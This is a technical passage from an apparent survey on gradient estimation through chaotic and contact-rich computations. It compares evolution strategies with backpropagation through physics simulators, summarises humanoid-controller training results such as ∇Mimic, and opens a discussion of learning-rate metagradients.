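ES also doesn't have to store the intermediate states that backpropagation needs. Its runs are independent, so many machines can share the work. In Salimans and colleagues' system, every machine had the random seeds of all the others and could reconstruct their perturbations, so the machines only had to exchange scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440. Each score requires a complete run, but Vicol and colleagues later removed that requirement with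 persistent ES, which updates the parameters after partial runs without the bias of truncation.

### Noise in the actions

Someone training a controller can add the noise to its actions instead of its parameters. Let p(a; θ) be the probability that a controller with parameters θ takes the actions a, and let R(a) be the resulting reward. The average reward is the sum of R(a) p(a; θ) over all possible actions, so its gradient is the sum of R(a) ∇p(a; θ). Since ∇p = p ∇ln p, we can write that sum as an average again:

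∇(average reward) = average of R(a) ∇ln p(a; θ)

This is the score-function estimator, called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning and the likelihood-ratio estimator in statistics. With Gaussian noise on the parameters instead of the actions, ∇ln p is u/σ and the formula becomes the ES formula.

The actions can be discrete. Suppose a controller goes left with probability p and right otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The average reward is p, so its slope with respect to p is 1. The estimator gives 1/p each time the controller goes left and 0 each time it goes right, so its average is also 1.

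The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of each action and of each response by the physics. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the action terms depend on θ. The physics terms therefore disappear from the gradient, so one has to differentiate only the controller, not the simulator. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, note that one can leave out the rewards that came before an action, since the action can't have affected them. This reduces the noise without adding bias.

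Whether to perturb actions or parameters depends mainly on the length of the run and the size of the controller. With action noise, ∇ln p is a sum of one random term per step. Salimans and colleagues calculate that its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps when no single action matters much, while the variance of the corresponding term for ES does not depend on that number. They tested this on the video game Pong by letting the controller act on every frame, or only on every second, third or fourth, and ES learned the game in about 100 updates each time. Suh and colleagues, however, prove a bound on the variance for action noise that grows with the number of steps times the number of action components and does not directly depend on the number of parameters.

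Salimans and colleagues compared ES with a well-tuned method that uses action noise, and neither was always better. To match the other method's final performance, ES needed 0.3 times as much simulated experience on a swimming robot and 7.9 times as much on a two-legged walker.

### The step and the ripple

The step function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 gives a smooth function whose slope at zero is the height of the bell curve there, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. But differentiating the step function at each sampled point gives 0 every time, because the function is flat on both sides of the jump.

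At the step, the ES estimate from one run is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average is the integral of u times the bell curve over the positive numbers, which is again 0.399. After 1,000 runs, the typical error is 0.018. Running them as 500 pairs lowers it to 0.013, and using them singly with the best baseline, which is 1/2 here, lowers it to 0.0095. However, one has to know or estimate the best baseline.

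For an objective that stays between 0 and 1, no smoothed slope can be steeper than 0.399/σ in any direction. The step reaches this limit exactly. Metz and colleagues make the general point that smoothing a bounded objective also bounds its gradient, however jagged the original is. Their rippled bowl is an example. At x = 5, the slope of the bowl is 0.1. With their noise of 0.3, we can calculate the variance of a single sample from the curve's formula, using the average height as the baseline for the zeroth-order estimator:

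| Ripple frequency w | First-order variance | Zeroth-order variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ripple) | 0.000036 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 507 | 0.076 |

Without the ripple, a single first-order sample is accurate to within about 0.006, while the zeroth-order estimator needs about 200 samples to be accurate to within 0.01. At w = 1,000, the first-order estimator needs about 5 million samples to reach an error of 0.01, and the zeroth-order estimator needs about 760. Once the ripple dominates, the variance of the first-order estimator is proportional to w².

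Parmas and colleagues found the same reversal in a standard control problem, in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright. They simulated 1,000 trajectories with a learned model of the physics while moving the controller's parameters along a line. The first-order gradient behaved well at one end of the line, but at the other its variance was about 400,000 times larger, and they estimated that an accurate gradient would take some 400 million trajectories. A zeroth-order estimator that used the noise in the model's predicted states was accurate with a few hundred. To check that this estimator was measuring a real slope, they compared its estimates with the change in the objective over a parameter step wide enough to pass over the ripples, and the two agreed.

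### What each parameter adds

ES becomes noisier as the number of parameters d grows. For a linear objective with gradient g, for example, a pair of runs gives the estimate (g · u) u. This equals g on average, but its average squared length is (d + 2)|g|², so its variance is (d + 1)|g|². Relative to |g|², the variance is about d, and averaging n pairs reduces it to about d/n.

A pair of runs measures the slope along only one random direction. In a million dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001.

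The optimizer has to compensate by taking smaller steps. Suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. A gradient descent step of size 1/M lowers the objective by at least |g|²/2M. For the ES estimate, the average reduction is at least

η|g|² − Mη²(d + 2)|g|²/2

With the best step size, η = 1/(M(d + 2)), the guaranteed reduction is d + 2 times smaller than for gradient descent. Nesterov, who later published the work with Vladimir Spokoiny, proved that such methods usually need at most about d times as many steps as gradient methods on convex objectives, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima.

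*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studied objectives that can be measured only on random samples of data. With two measurements per step on the same sample, the error after k steps is proportional to √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) when using gradients. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about d times as many steps, which agrees with Nesterov's result. The paper also proved that no method using pairs of measurements can do better on every problem of this kind, apart from constant or logarithmic factors.

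These bounds describe the worst case, and a particular problem can be much easier than d implies. Salimans and colleagues give the example of duplicating every input to a linear model, which doubles the number of parameters but leaves the behavior of ES unchanged after rescaling the noise and step size. In their Atari experiments, the larger of two networks did slightly better on average. The difficulty depends on the number of directions in which the objective really varies, and a common explanation for why ES can fine-tune language models with billions of parameters is that this number is small.

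One can try to exploit this by perturbing the parameters only within a subspace of r dimensions. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend this approach and argue that zeroth-order methods are "underexplored, not underpowered". The relative variance falls from about d to about r, but the estimate now averages to only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. If the subspace is random, that part has only r/d of the gradient's squared length, and by the step-size calculation above, this loss cancels the benefit of the lower variance. The method therefore helps only if one can find a subspace that contains more than r/d of the gradient's squared length.

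Liu and colleagues also suggest a test for whether poor results come from the method or the task. It replaces the difference between two scores with the exact slope along the same random direction, which software can compute without a backward pass. If this version succeeds where the zeroth-order method fails, the task isn't the obstacle. The test would mislead on a chaotic objective, because the exact slope is unreliable there.

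### A break-even horizon

First-order noise grows with the length of a chaotic run, and ES noise grows with the number of parameters. A rough calculation shows where they cross. Suppose the smoothed gradient keeps the same size as the run gets longer. Sampled gradients grow as e^(λT) over T steps, where λ is the leading Lyapunov exponent, so the first-order relative variance grows as e^(2λT). Setting this equal to d, the relative variance of ES, gives

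T = ln(d) / 2λ

| Lyapunov exponent λ | Break-even with a million parameters | Break-even with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 691 steps | 1,036 steps |
| 0.1 | 69 steps | 104 steps |
| 0.693 (logistic map) | 10 steps | 15 steps |

These figures are only illustrative because the calculation leaves out constant factors. But those factors enter through a logarithm, so an error of a factor of 100 in either variance moves the break-even point by only 23 steps when λ is 0.1. For the same reason, the number of parameters matters much less than the exponent. Going from a million parameters to a billion makes the break-even run 50% longer, whereas doubling the exponent halves it.

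At the break-even point with a million parameters, both estimators have a relative variance of about a million, so either would need over a million samples to give an accurate gradient. An optimizer can make progress with much noisier estimates if it takes small steps, but it then needs many of them. Adding noise to the actions can reduce the variance. If the relative variance with action noise is roughly the number of time steps times the number of action components, then for a robot with eight motors and λ = 0.1 it falls below that of the first-order estimator after about 27 time steps, however many parameters the controller has.

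### Mixing the two estimators

We don't have to choose between the estimators. Suppose two independent estimates of the same gradient are both correct on average, and their variances are V₁ for first-order and V₀ for zeroth-order. If the first-order estimate gets weight a and the other gets 1 − a, the variance of the mixture is

a²V₁ + (1 − a)²V₀

The mixture's variance is smallest when a = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), which makes each estimate's weight inversely proportional to its variance. The mixture then has variance V₀V₁/(V₀ + V₁), which is lower than that of either estimate. With variances of 4 and 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the mixture has variance 0.8.

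Mixing helps most when the two variances are equal, in which case it halves the variance. When they are far apart, the mixture is barely better than the better estimator alone. For the ripple at w = 100, the first-order estimate would get a weight of 1.5% and reduce the variance by 1.5%. This simple form of mixing is useful mainly because it switches automatically to the better estimator as the optimizer moves between smooth and chaotic regions.

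Parmas and colleagues improved on the idea by mixing at every step of the backward pass. Starting from the end of the run, their algorithm computes first-order and zeroth-order estimates of how the current step affects the total cost, averages them with inverse-variance weights, and passes the result back to the previous step. First-order information travels back through short stretches, where the product of Jacobians is still small, and the zeroth-order estimate takes over before the product explodes. In the chaotic region of the cart-and-pole problem, the full first-order gradient had over a million times the variance of the other estimators, so simple mixing would have gained nothing. Mixing at every step still cut the variance by 10 to 50% with up to 250 trajectories.

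They then trained controllers with each estimator, repeating every experiment 100 times. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded:

| Task | First-order | Zeroth-order | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, 1/100 of the standard noise variance | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Cart and pole, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart and pole, 16 times the standard noise variance | 11% | 45% | 40% |
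| Balancing a unicycle | 80% | 47% | 94% |

The zeroth-order estimator did poorly when there was little noise, because the trajectories stayed close together and their costs hardly differed. Multiplying the noise variance in the learned model by 100 during training raised the mixed method's success rate from 82% to 96%. But with a different cost function that allowed the pole to swing up from either side, the mixed method succeeded only about half the time, and an older method that doesn't sample trajectories did better.

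Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, also weighted two estimators this way. But the weights have to come from measured variances, and on a step function the measured variance of the first-order estimate is zero. Inverse-variance mixing then gives all the weight to the first-order estimate, which is wrong. Suh and colleagues' α-order estimator guards against this by limiting the first-order weight when the two estimates disagree.

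### What smoothing cannot do

Smoothing changes the objective, so the best parameters for the smoothed version may not be the best for the original. Nesterov proved that if the objective's slope is never steeper than K, smoothing with noise of scale σ in each of d parameters shifts its value by at most σK√d. This limit can be large, because noise of only 0.01 in each of a million parameters adds up to a perturbation of length 10. Smoothing raises a quadratic bowl by the same amount everywhere, so the minimum stays in place. But under noise of 0.3, a hole 0.01 wide and 1 deep becomes a dip about 0.013 deep, which an optimizer working on the smoothed objective would probably miss.

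Losing such a hole can help if the solution has to tolerate small errors. In Suh and colleagues' example of the ball and the pivoting bar, the best throw for the original objective is right at the edge of missing. The smoothed objective's optimum is a safe distance from the edge, because throws aimed near the edge sometimes miss when perturbed, which lowers their average.

A flat region also stays flat if the noise doesn't reach beyond it. Noise of standard deviation 1 crosses the step function's jump about once in 740 runs from three units below it, and about once in a billion from six units below. Tripling the noise makes crossings common again at three units, but it also blurs the rest of the function more. In high dimensions, even a long perturbation may move very little in the direction that matters. A perturbation of length 10 in a million dimensions typically moves only 0.01 along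 any one direction chosen in advance.

Salimans and colleagues ran into this kind of flatness on some Atari games. Randomly perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores differed too little to guide ES well. Normalizing the signals inside the network made its actions vary with the screen, and ES then matched action-noise methods on most games. On some robot tasks, continuous actions changed too little under perturbation, so the researchers made the controller less smooth by limiting it to 10 settings for each action component.

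Some objectives are flat at almost every scale. One example is finding a secret subset of the positions in an m-bit string, where each string's label is its parity on that subset, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of 1s at those positions. A guess that is wrong about at least one position predicts the label correctly for exactly half of all strings, which is no better than chance. Getting closer to the secret subset therefore doesn't improve the score until the guess is exactly right.

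Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that switching to a different parametrization or a bigger network doesn't help. They fixed a network's weights and asked how much its gradient varies from one secret subset to another. The variance is at most

G² / 2^m

where G² bounds the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output. For the squared error, the proof is short. The secret subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between the label and the derivative of the output. The 2^m possible parities are completely uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of their correlations with any one function add up to at most that function's average square. That total is at most G², and dividing it among 2^m parities gives the bound. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically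 no more than 1/32,768 of G.

In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any parity function, performed worse as the number of bits grew. At around 30 bits, it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

Smoothing can't recover the missing information, because a smoothed gradient is an average of gradients at nearby points, and each of those is almost the same for every secret subset. Scores don't help either, because any fixed network's accuracy is very close to 50% for nearly all the subsets. But the problem is easy for a method that uses individual examples. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the subset from slightly more than m of them.

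The bound applies to gradients averaged over all possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out learning from gradients computed on a few examples. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* treats the small errors in an averaged gradient as arbitrary, but the gradient from a few examples contains information about those particular examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with m, given small enough batches and carefully constructed starting weights that don't depend on the secret subset.

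A more ordinary solution is to give credit for partial progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task in which each example is a set of small pictures of slanted lines, and the label is the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. They trained one network for 20,000 steps on the final label alone, and another for 2,500 steps with the direction of each line as an additional label. As they added pictures to each set, the first network fell further behind, until it made no progress. The additional labels gave the second network a useful gradient for recognizing each line's direction, so it could learn the directions before it got the parity right.

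## Training robot controllers through a physics simulator

A simulator computes a robot's run step by step. If the simulator is differentiable, it also provides the Jacobian of each step, so backpropagation can compute how each weight in the controller affected the total reward. Zeroth-order methods get much less information from each run, and training a humanoid with them takes hours or days on a GPU. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about whether the simulator's gradients are good enough to use instead. Most problems with these gradients come from contact, such as a foot striking the ground or one leg brushing against the other.

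### Why contact is hard to differentiate

Many simulators treat the ground as a stiff spring that pushes back with a force of k times the depth a foot has sunk. If a foot of mass m is deeper by a small distance x, it gains an extra upward velocity of kxΔt/m during a step of length Δt. The Jacobian therefore contains the entry kΔt/m. Real floors are very hard, so k is large in a realistic simulator, and the Jacobian has large entries wherever something touches the ground.

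Contact also creates jumps. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, the goal is to throw a ball as far as possible over a wall. A throw that just clears the top lands well beyond it, but a slightly lower one hits the wall and drops. Friction also jumps, because it reverses direction as soon as the sliding does. Simulators often replace this jump with a continuous but very steep ramp.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiffContact* that even an exact derivative holds the type of contact fixed. When a foot is pressed firmly to the ground, the derivative describes only what happens while the foot stays there, so it doesn't show the optimizer that lifting or sliding the foot might be better.

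Repeated impacts can make the motion chaotic. Suppose a ball travels one meter between head-on bounces off round pegs with a radius of 10 centimeters. If its path shifts sideways by a small distance of x meters, it hits the peg at a point where the surface is angled x/0.1 radians differently, which changes the direction of its rebound by twice that, or 20x radians. Over the next meter this adds 20x to the original shift, so the ball reaches the next peg 21x meters off course. Five such bounces magnify the original shift more than 4 million times.

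### The early results favored PPO

In 2021, Metz and colleagues trained the simulated Ant to walk using gradients, but this worked only when they truncated backpropagation to a narrow range of window lengths. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard zeroth-order method in robotics, easily beat all their gradient-based runs. PPO uses the score-function estimator with noise in the actions and limits how far each update can change the controller. Metz and colleagues were surprised that gradients seemed to make the problem more complex, since black-box methods solved it reliably without special tuning. However, their gradient method was fairly basic, because truncation dropped the effects beyond each window and they put nothing in their place.

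Suh and colleagues asked in 2022 which properties of a task make first-order gradients fail. They used small problems in which they could isolate each difficulty:

| Task | First-order estimator | Zeroth-order estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball over a wall | Got stuck in a flat region | Found the optimum |
| Strike a pivoting bar with a ball | Went past the edge and never recovered | Settled at a safe distance from the edge |
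| Push one block with another, soft contact (k = 10) | Better | Worse |
| The same, stiff contact (k = 1,000) | Worse | Better |
| Move one block by friction with another | Improved quickly, then got much worse | Succeeded |
| Hit balls to a target with a paddle | Missed many balls | Succeeded |

They attributed the failures to high variance from stiff contact and to bias at jumps and very steep ramps. The bias also causes inverse-variance mixing to fail.

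Their α-order estimator therefore adds a limit on the first-order weight α. Let B be the distance between the two gradient estimates, ε a bound on the error of the zeroth-order one, and E the largest total error that the user will accept. The estimator starts from the inverse-variance weight and reduces it if necessary until

ε + αB ≤ E

If the estimates differ by 10, with ε = 1 and E = 3, the first-order weight can be at most 0.2. If ε exceeds E, the first-order weight is zero. The mixed estimator succeeded on all the tasks in the table, and it learned slightly faster than the zeroth-order estimator on the friction and paddle tasks.

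Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2026 and found the α-order estimator hard to use. The right value of E ranged from 0.005 on one task to 100 million on another. With only 10 samples, ε became so large that the method discarded the first-order gradient, even though that gradient's low variance is most useful when samples are few.

They proposed a simpler check for jumps. On a quadratic objective with noise of size σ in each parameter, the variance of the sampled slopes is exactly

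2V/σ² − 2|g|²

where V is the variance of the objective's sampled values and g is the average slope. If the measured variance of the slopes falls far below this figure, the values are changing in a way that the slopes don't explain, so there is probably a jump nearby. The method then uses only the zeroth-order estimate. On the step function, for example, the values vary between 0 and 1 while every sampled slope is zero, so the check catches the problem. A single setting for how far the variance may fall worked on all of Suh and colleagues' tasks, even with few samples.

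Jumps mattered less on standard robot benchmarks. Onoda and colleagues made the contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The α-order estimator did no better than plain inverse-variance mixing, even when tuned for each robot. Choosing the mixture separately for each time step and each component of the action did best on both robots. They had also expected bias when pushing a block with stiff contact, but found high variance instead. So jumps can ruin a task that depends on one particular event, such as clearing a wall, but variance is the bigger obstacle in ordinary walking, where many contacts each matter a little.

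### Short windows with a learned value function

Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC) reduces that variance by differentiating through only a short window. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, fill in what truncation leaves out with a value function, a second neural network that estimates the future reward from any state. The objective for a window of h steps is

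r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γ^(h−1) r(h−1) + γ^h V(s(h))

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and V(s(h)) is the value function's estimate for the state at the end of the window. Backpropagation goes through h steps of physics and then through V, a smooth function, instead of the hundreds of steps that follow. The next window starts where the last one ended. The value function learns from the rewards the robot receives, which requires no derivatives of the physics.

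To show why this helps, Xu and colleagues varied a single weight in a trained humanoid controller. Over 1,000 steps, the objective was jagged and broken, and the gradient's norm exceeded a million. Over a 32-step window, their objective was a smooth approximation of the same curve. They also softened the contacts in their simulator. On a humanoid driven by simulated muscles, SHAC cut training time more than 17-fold compared with the best established reinforcement learning method. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) later described exploding gradients and empirical bias as "largely solved" by this approach.

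The best window length depends on the task. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, proved that the gap between the first-order and zeroth-order gradients over H steps is at most proportional to

H (1/2 + F^(H−1))

where F is the most that one step of the physics can stretch a small change. If F is 1.5, halving the window from 32 steps to 16 reduces the power of F from about 290,000 to about 440. This is a worst case, but they saw the same pattern when they simulated a ball rebounding from a wall. The error stayed low until the ball hit the wall, and then it grew.

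An early version of AHAC ended each window at the moment of stiff contact. It beat SHAC on a single simulated Hopper but did not help when many robots ran in parallel, probably because the robots' windows then had different lengths. The final version adjusts one shared window length during training to keep the physics within a stiffness limit. It earned 40% more reward than zeroth-order baselines across a set of walking tasks. With fixed windows, Ant did best at about 28 steps, close to the period of its gait.

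The weak point of short windows is the value function, because the gradient uses the function's slope, while ordinary training fits only its values. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier, 2025) also trains the slope, using the simulator's derivatives one step at a time. This avoids the long product of Jacobians that can make gradients explode. On the Ant task, the method made early learning faster and smoother but did not raise the final reward.

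### A few bad samples

SHAC still failed at whole-body control of a humanoid. In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints, to imitate 40 recordings of human movement totaling almost two and a half hours. The controller acts 50 times a second and earns reward at every step for matching the recorded positions and velocities. Imitating every recording perfectly scores 1, and a controller that falls earns nothing for the rest of that recording.

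SHAC stops training when the gradient's length exceeds a million. On this task, that happened in all three runs within four minutes, at an average score of 0.38. Lu and Chen then examined the gradient of each sample, meaning one action of one simulated robot. In the update that stopped one of their runs, a single sample out of 131,072 had a gradient 2.2 billion times as long as the median. Until then, even the 99.9th percentile of gradient lengths had stayed flat.

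The extreme values come from specific events, such as the robot's feet almost touching. The direction in which the feet would push each other apart then depends very strongly on their exact positions, and its derivative grows as one over the distance between them. When the derivatives were computed exactly, some samples reached 6.5 × 10²⁴ times the median, and some were infinite. Lu and Chen's simulator freezes this part of the derivative when surfaces come within a millimeter of each other, and has a similar rule for limbs that are nearly parallel. But training without these rules gave practically the same score after an hour and a half, so the clipping described next could handle the extreme samples by itself.

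∇Mimic limits each sample's gradient g to three times the median length in the batch:

g ← g × min(1, 3 × median length / length of g)

Suppose 999 samples have useful gradients of length 1 that point the same way, and one has a gradient of length a billion. Their average is about a million long and points almost exactly along the bad gradient. Ordinary clipping shrinks this average to a chosen length, say 1, which reduces the useful part to about a millionth. Clipping each gradient to length 3 before averaging limits the bad one's contribution to at most 0.003. This works because most of the batch is sound, and it would not help if every gradient had exploded. It introduces some bias because it shortens between 9 and 21% of the gradients, but it keeps their directions.

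The next step turns the clipped gradients into target actions. Each target is the action the robot took plus a small change along its gradient, scaled so that the typical change across the batch is a fixed angle. The controller then takes several training steps toward these targets, which makes more use of each compute-intensive simulation. With clipping, no target moves the joints by more than 0.13 radians on average. Because the scaling fixes the typical change across the batch, a single extreme sample without clipping would move its own target by about 15 radians and the others by almost nothing.

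Lu and Chen also needed gradients that were fast to compute, so they wrote a simulator, NablaEngine, for this one robot and worked out its derivatives by hand. For 4,096 robots in parallel, NablaEngine computes a control step and its gradient in 1.78 milliseconds, compared with 21 milliseconds for an experimental differentiable version of MuJoCo Warp, a general simulator of the same physics. An earlier version of ∇Mimic learned equally well per update on both simulators, but training took 4.7 times as long on MuJoCo Warp.

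### How ∇Mimic compares

The table gives the average score at the end of training and the time needed to reach each of two scores. PPO scored 0.721 in a separate six-hour run, and SuperMimic's developers reported a score of 0.866 after three hours. SuperMimic and InstantTrack backpropagate through a world model, a neural network trained to predict what the simulator will do next.

| Method | Final score | Minutes to 0.721 | Minutes to 0.866 |
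|---|---|---|---|
| ∇Mimic | 0.929 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| InstantTrack | 0.890 | 1.5 | 33 |
| SuperMimic, official code | 0.838 | 16 | Not reached |
| PPO, runs of 14 to 17 hours | 0.782 | 266 | Not reached |

With its guard relaxed, SHAC also learned, but it needed three hours to reach 0.820. ∇Mimic passed that score in under three minutes.

Some of ∇Mimic's speed comes from design choices unrelated to gradients. For example, its controller outputs a correction to the recorded pose instead of the whole pose, so even an untrained controller roughly follows the recording. An earlier version that lacked this and several other improvements took about half an hour to reach 0.82. PPO never reached that score, so the design choices can't explain most of the gap. PPO also fell short in the SuperMimic developers' own tests, scoring only 0.72 after 18 hours on eight GPUs.

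Lu and Chen then removed one component at a time from an earlier version that scored 0.871 after about 1.6 hours. Without clipping, all three runs diverged. Taking one training step per simulation instead of several lowered the score by 0.041. The exact clipping threshold mattered little. Training was stable with limits of 1, 10 or 30 times the median, and the choice of limit lowered the score by at most 0.02.

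Window length mattered more. With 16 steps, every run diverged within minutes because the value function's estimates grew out of control. With 32 steps, one run in four diverged the same way and the rest scored between 0.815 and 0.841. Windows of 64 steps scored highest, at 0.869. Windows of 128 steps were stable but allowed only half as many updates in the same time, and scored 0.839. So a window can also be too short, because it then relies heavily on a value function that may be wrong.

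Two controllers from earlier versions, one trained for less than ten minutes, ran on a physical G1 without adjustment. Each performed seven trials of walking, dancing and fighting moves, lasting up to 35 seconds, without falling. The trials were short, took place on a flat floor and used movements from the training set, but they show that the controllers do not only exploit quirks of the simulator.

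### Smoothing the contacts

Another way to keep the gradients manageable is to soften the simulated ground, but a controller trained on soft ground may fail on a hard floor. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Bundled Contact Gradients* by training a G1 robot to run, jump, fight and dance at three levels of contact stiffness, then testing each controller in a different simulator. The robot fell in all 20 tests at the softest setting, in 16 at the middle setting and in none at the stiffest.

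The method keeps the contact stiff and averages its gradient. Whenever a foot presses down with more than 400 newtons, which is more than the robot's weight, the simulator makes ten copies of the robot. It shifts the foot in each copy by about a centimeter, changes the foot's velocity slightly, and runs the copies for two control steps. The simulation then continues from their average state, and the backward pass uses the average of their gradients. Unlike AHAC's first version, which ended the window at a stiff contact, this method preserves information about how an action affects the motion after the impact.

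The method earned rewards similar to PPO's with less than a tenth as many simulated steps, while ordinary SHAC stalled. In the second simulator, the method's average position error was 13.5 centimeters on the fighting moves, compared with 34.3 for PPO. On the run, the errors were 34.1 centimeters for the method and 42.8 for PPO. The two were nearly equal on the dance. PPO's error was slightly lower on the jump, but its robot kept both feet on the ground. The new controllers also worked on a real G1. Aditya and colleagues trained a separate controller for each 15-second movement, so these results are narrower than ∇Mimic's. The copies also take extra memory and computation, and the method could be slower than PPO on tasks with constant hard contact.

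Averaging derivatives helps only when the contact force is steep but continuous. If the force were discontinuous, the derivative from each of the ten copies would be the slope on its side of the jump, and the average would leave out the jump, as the first-order estimator does on the step function.

Kim and colleagues simulate motion with hard contact but compute its derivative from a slightly relaxed version of the contact laws, in which a planted foot can begin to lift or slide. A four-legged robot learned to trot from 100,000 simulated steps in under two minutes. Without further training, the real robot withstood pushes and crossed debris and slippery ground.

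A gradient can apparently be useful without being exact. Lu and Chen reached a similar conclusion when they corrected a small approximation in how their simulator treats motors at their force limit. The correction changed about a fifth of the gradients they checked, but the controller learned no better.

### Gradients from a learned world model

A world model avoids infinite derivatives because it is an ordinary neural network. The sizes of its weight matrices limit how much one predicted step can stretch a small change, whatever state the robot is in. The simulator that supplies its training data doesn't have to be differentiable. Metz and colleagues listed learned models among the alternatives in 2021.

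The drawback is that a world model's gradient comes from a different system than the one the robot runs in. Lu and Chen measured the difference by computing the world model's gradient and the simulator's exact gradient along the same simulated trajectories. For most samples, the two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a typical cosine of 0.9. For the largest 0.1% of exact gradients, the world model's gradient was typically less than half as long and sometimes pointed the opposite way. The world model therefore mostly shrinks the gradients of the same rare samples that ∇Mimic clips.

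In the table above, InstantTrack passed PPO's six-hour score as quickly as ∇Mimic did, so most of the early advantage over PPO comes from using derivatives at all, whether exact or learned. Exact derivatives made a difference later, when ∇Mimic reached InstantTrack's final score in 17 minutes instead of 2.6 hours and then exceeded it. Adding ∇Mimic's clipping and target actions to a version of InstantTrack did not help, which would be expected if InstantTrack's gradients had no infinite samples to remove.

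World models are especially useful when no suitable differentiable simulator exists. In *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to move objects along given paths, including objects it had not seen before. Their system also learns where its derivatives are unreliable. On 2% of the simulated steps, it nudges the arm's action in both directions, measures the effect in the simulator, and checks whether the world model's derivative points in the right direction. During training, the gradient fades out after steps identified as unreliable, and the system relies on the value function instead. The method needed 12.7 times fewer simulator steps than PPO to reach the same success rate, and its controller worked on a real arm.

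### Long horizons and sparse rewards

By late 2026, gradients through contact could train controllers for real humanoids much faster than PPO could. Clipping or averaging limits the effect of rare extreme samples, and a specialized simulator or a world model makes the gradients practical to compute. But none of these methods backpropagates through a whole run of 400 steps, which failed in 2021. ∇Mimic's window of 64 steps covers 1.3 seconds, and SHAC and bundled contact gradients use 32 steps.

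Backpropagating through long windows remains difficult. When SHAC was run on the G1 without gradient clipping, the largest gradient in a batch grew by eight or nine orders of magnitude over 32 steps of backpropagation, while the median stayed flat. A world model's gradients also grew with the number of backpropagation steps, so even a smooth model can't be differentiated over an arbitrarily long run.

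The tasks also suit short windows. In motion tracking, every step earns a reward that increases as the robot gets closer to the recorded pose, so the gradient nearly always points in a useful direction. Lu and Chen say that exact gradients help most on such tasks, and that first-order methods may not be worthwhile when the reward comes seconds later.

Suppose a robot must fetch an object and earns a reward only on delivery, a minute after it starts. At 50 actions a second, the task takes 3,000 steps, and a 64-step window covers about 2% of them. In almost every window the reward is zero whatever the robot does, so its gradient is also zero, and the policy can learn only from the value function. The value function is uninformative until some run has succeeded, and a first-order method is no better than PPO at producing that first success.

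## Tuning a training run: learned optimizers, hyperparameters and data weights

The reward in a training run also comes late, because the inner loop may update a model's weights thousands of times before anyone can measure how well the trained model performs. The outer loop can adjust a single learning rate (the step size of the inner loop), the weights of a learned optimizer that replaces the usual update rule, or a separate weight for every training example.

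### One learning rate

Take a model with a single weight w and the loss w²/2, whose curvature is 1. The gradient is w, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate θ multiplies w by 1 − θ. If w starts at 1, the loss after T steps is (1 − θ)^(2T)/2, and its slope with respect to θ is

−T (1 − θ)^(2T−1)

Raising the learning rate θ by about 10%, from 1.9 to 2.1, increases the slope after 100 steps from about 8 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.7 × 10¹⁰, a factor of more than 10¹⁷. An outer loop that changes θ in proportion to the slope would barely move from 1.9 and would overshoot by a huge amount from 2.1. The slope has the right sign in both cases, so clipping it would be enough to fix the problem in this example.

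In a model with many weights, each gradient descent update with learning rate θ has the Jacobian I − θH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Metz and colleagues pointed out in 2018 work on learned optimizers that the metagradient contains products of these Jacobians over the whole run. Each Jacobian stretches any direction in which the curvature is negative or greater than 2/θ. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent on a full dataset tends to raise the largest curvature until it hovers around 2/θ.

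The weight in the quadratic example grows without bound when θ is above 2. On other losses, it can stay bounded and become chaotic. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss 4w³/3 − 3w²/2, gradient descent replaces w with w − (4w² − 3w) = 4w(1 − w), which is the logistic map. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent on the same loss settles at the minimum, w = 3/4.

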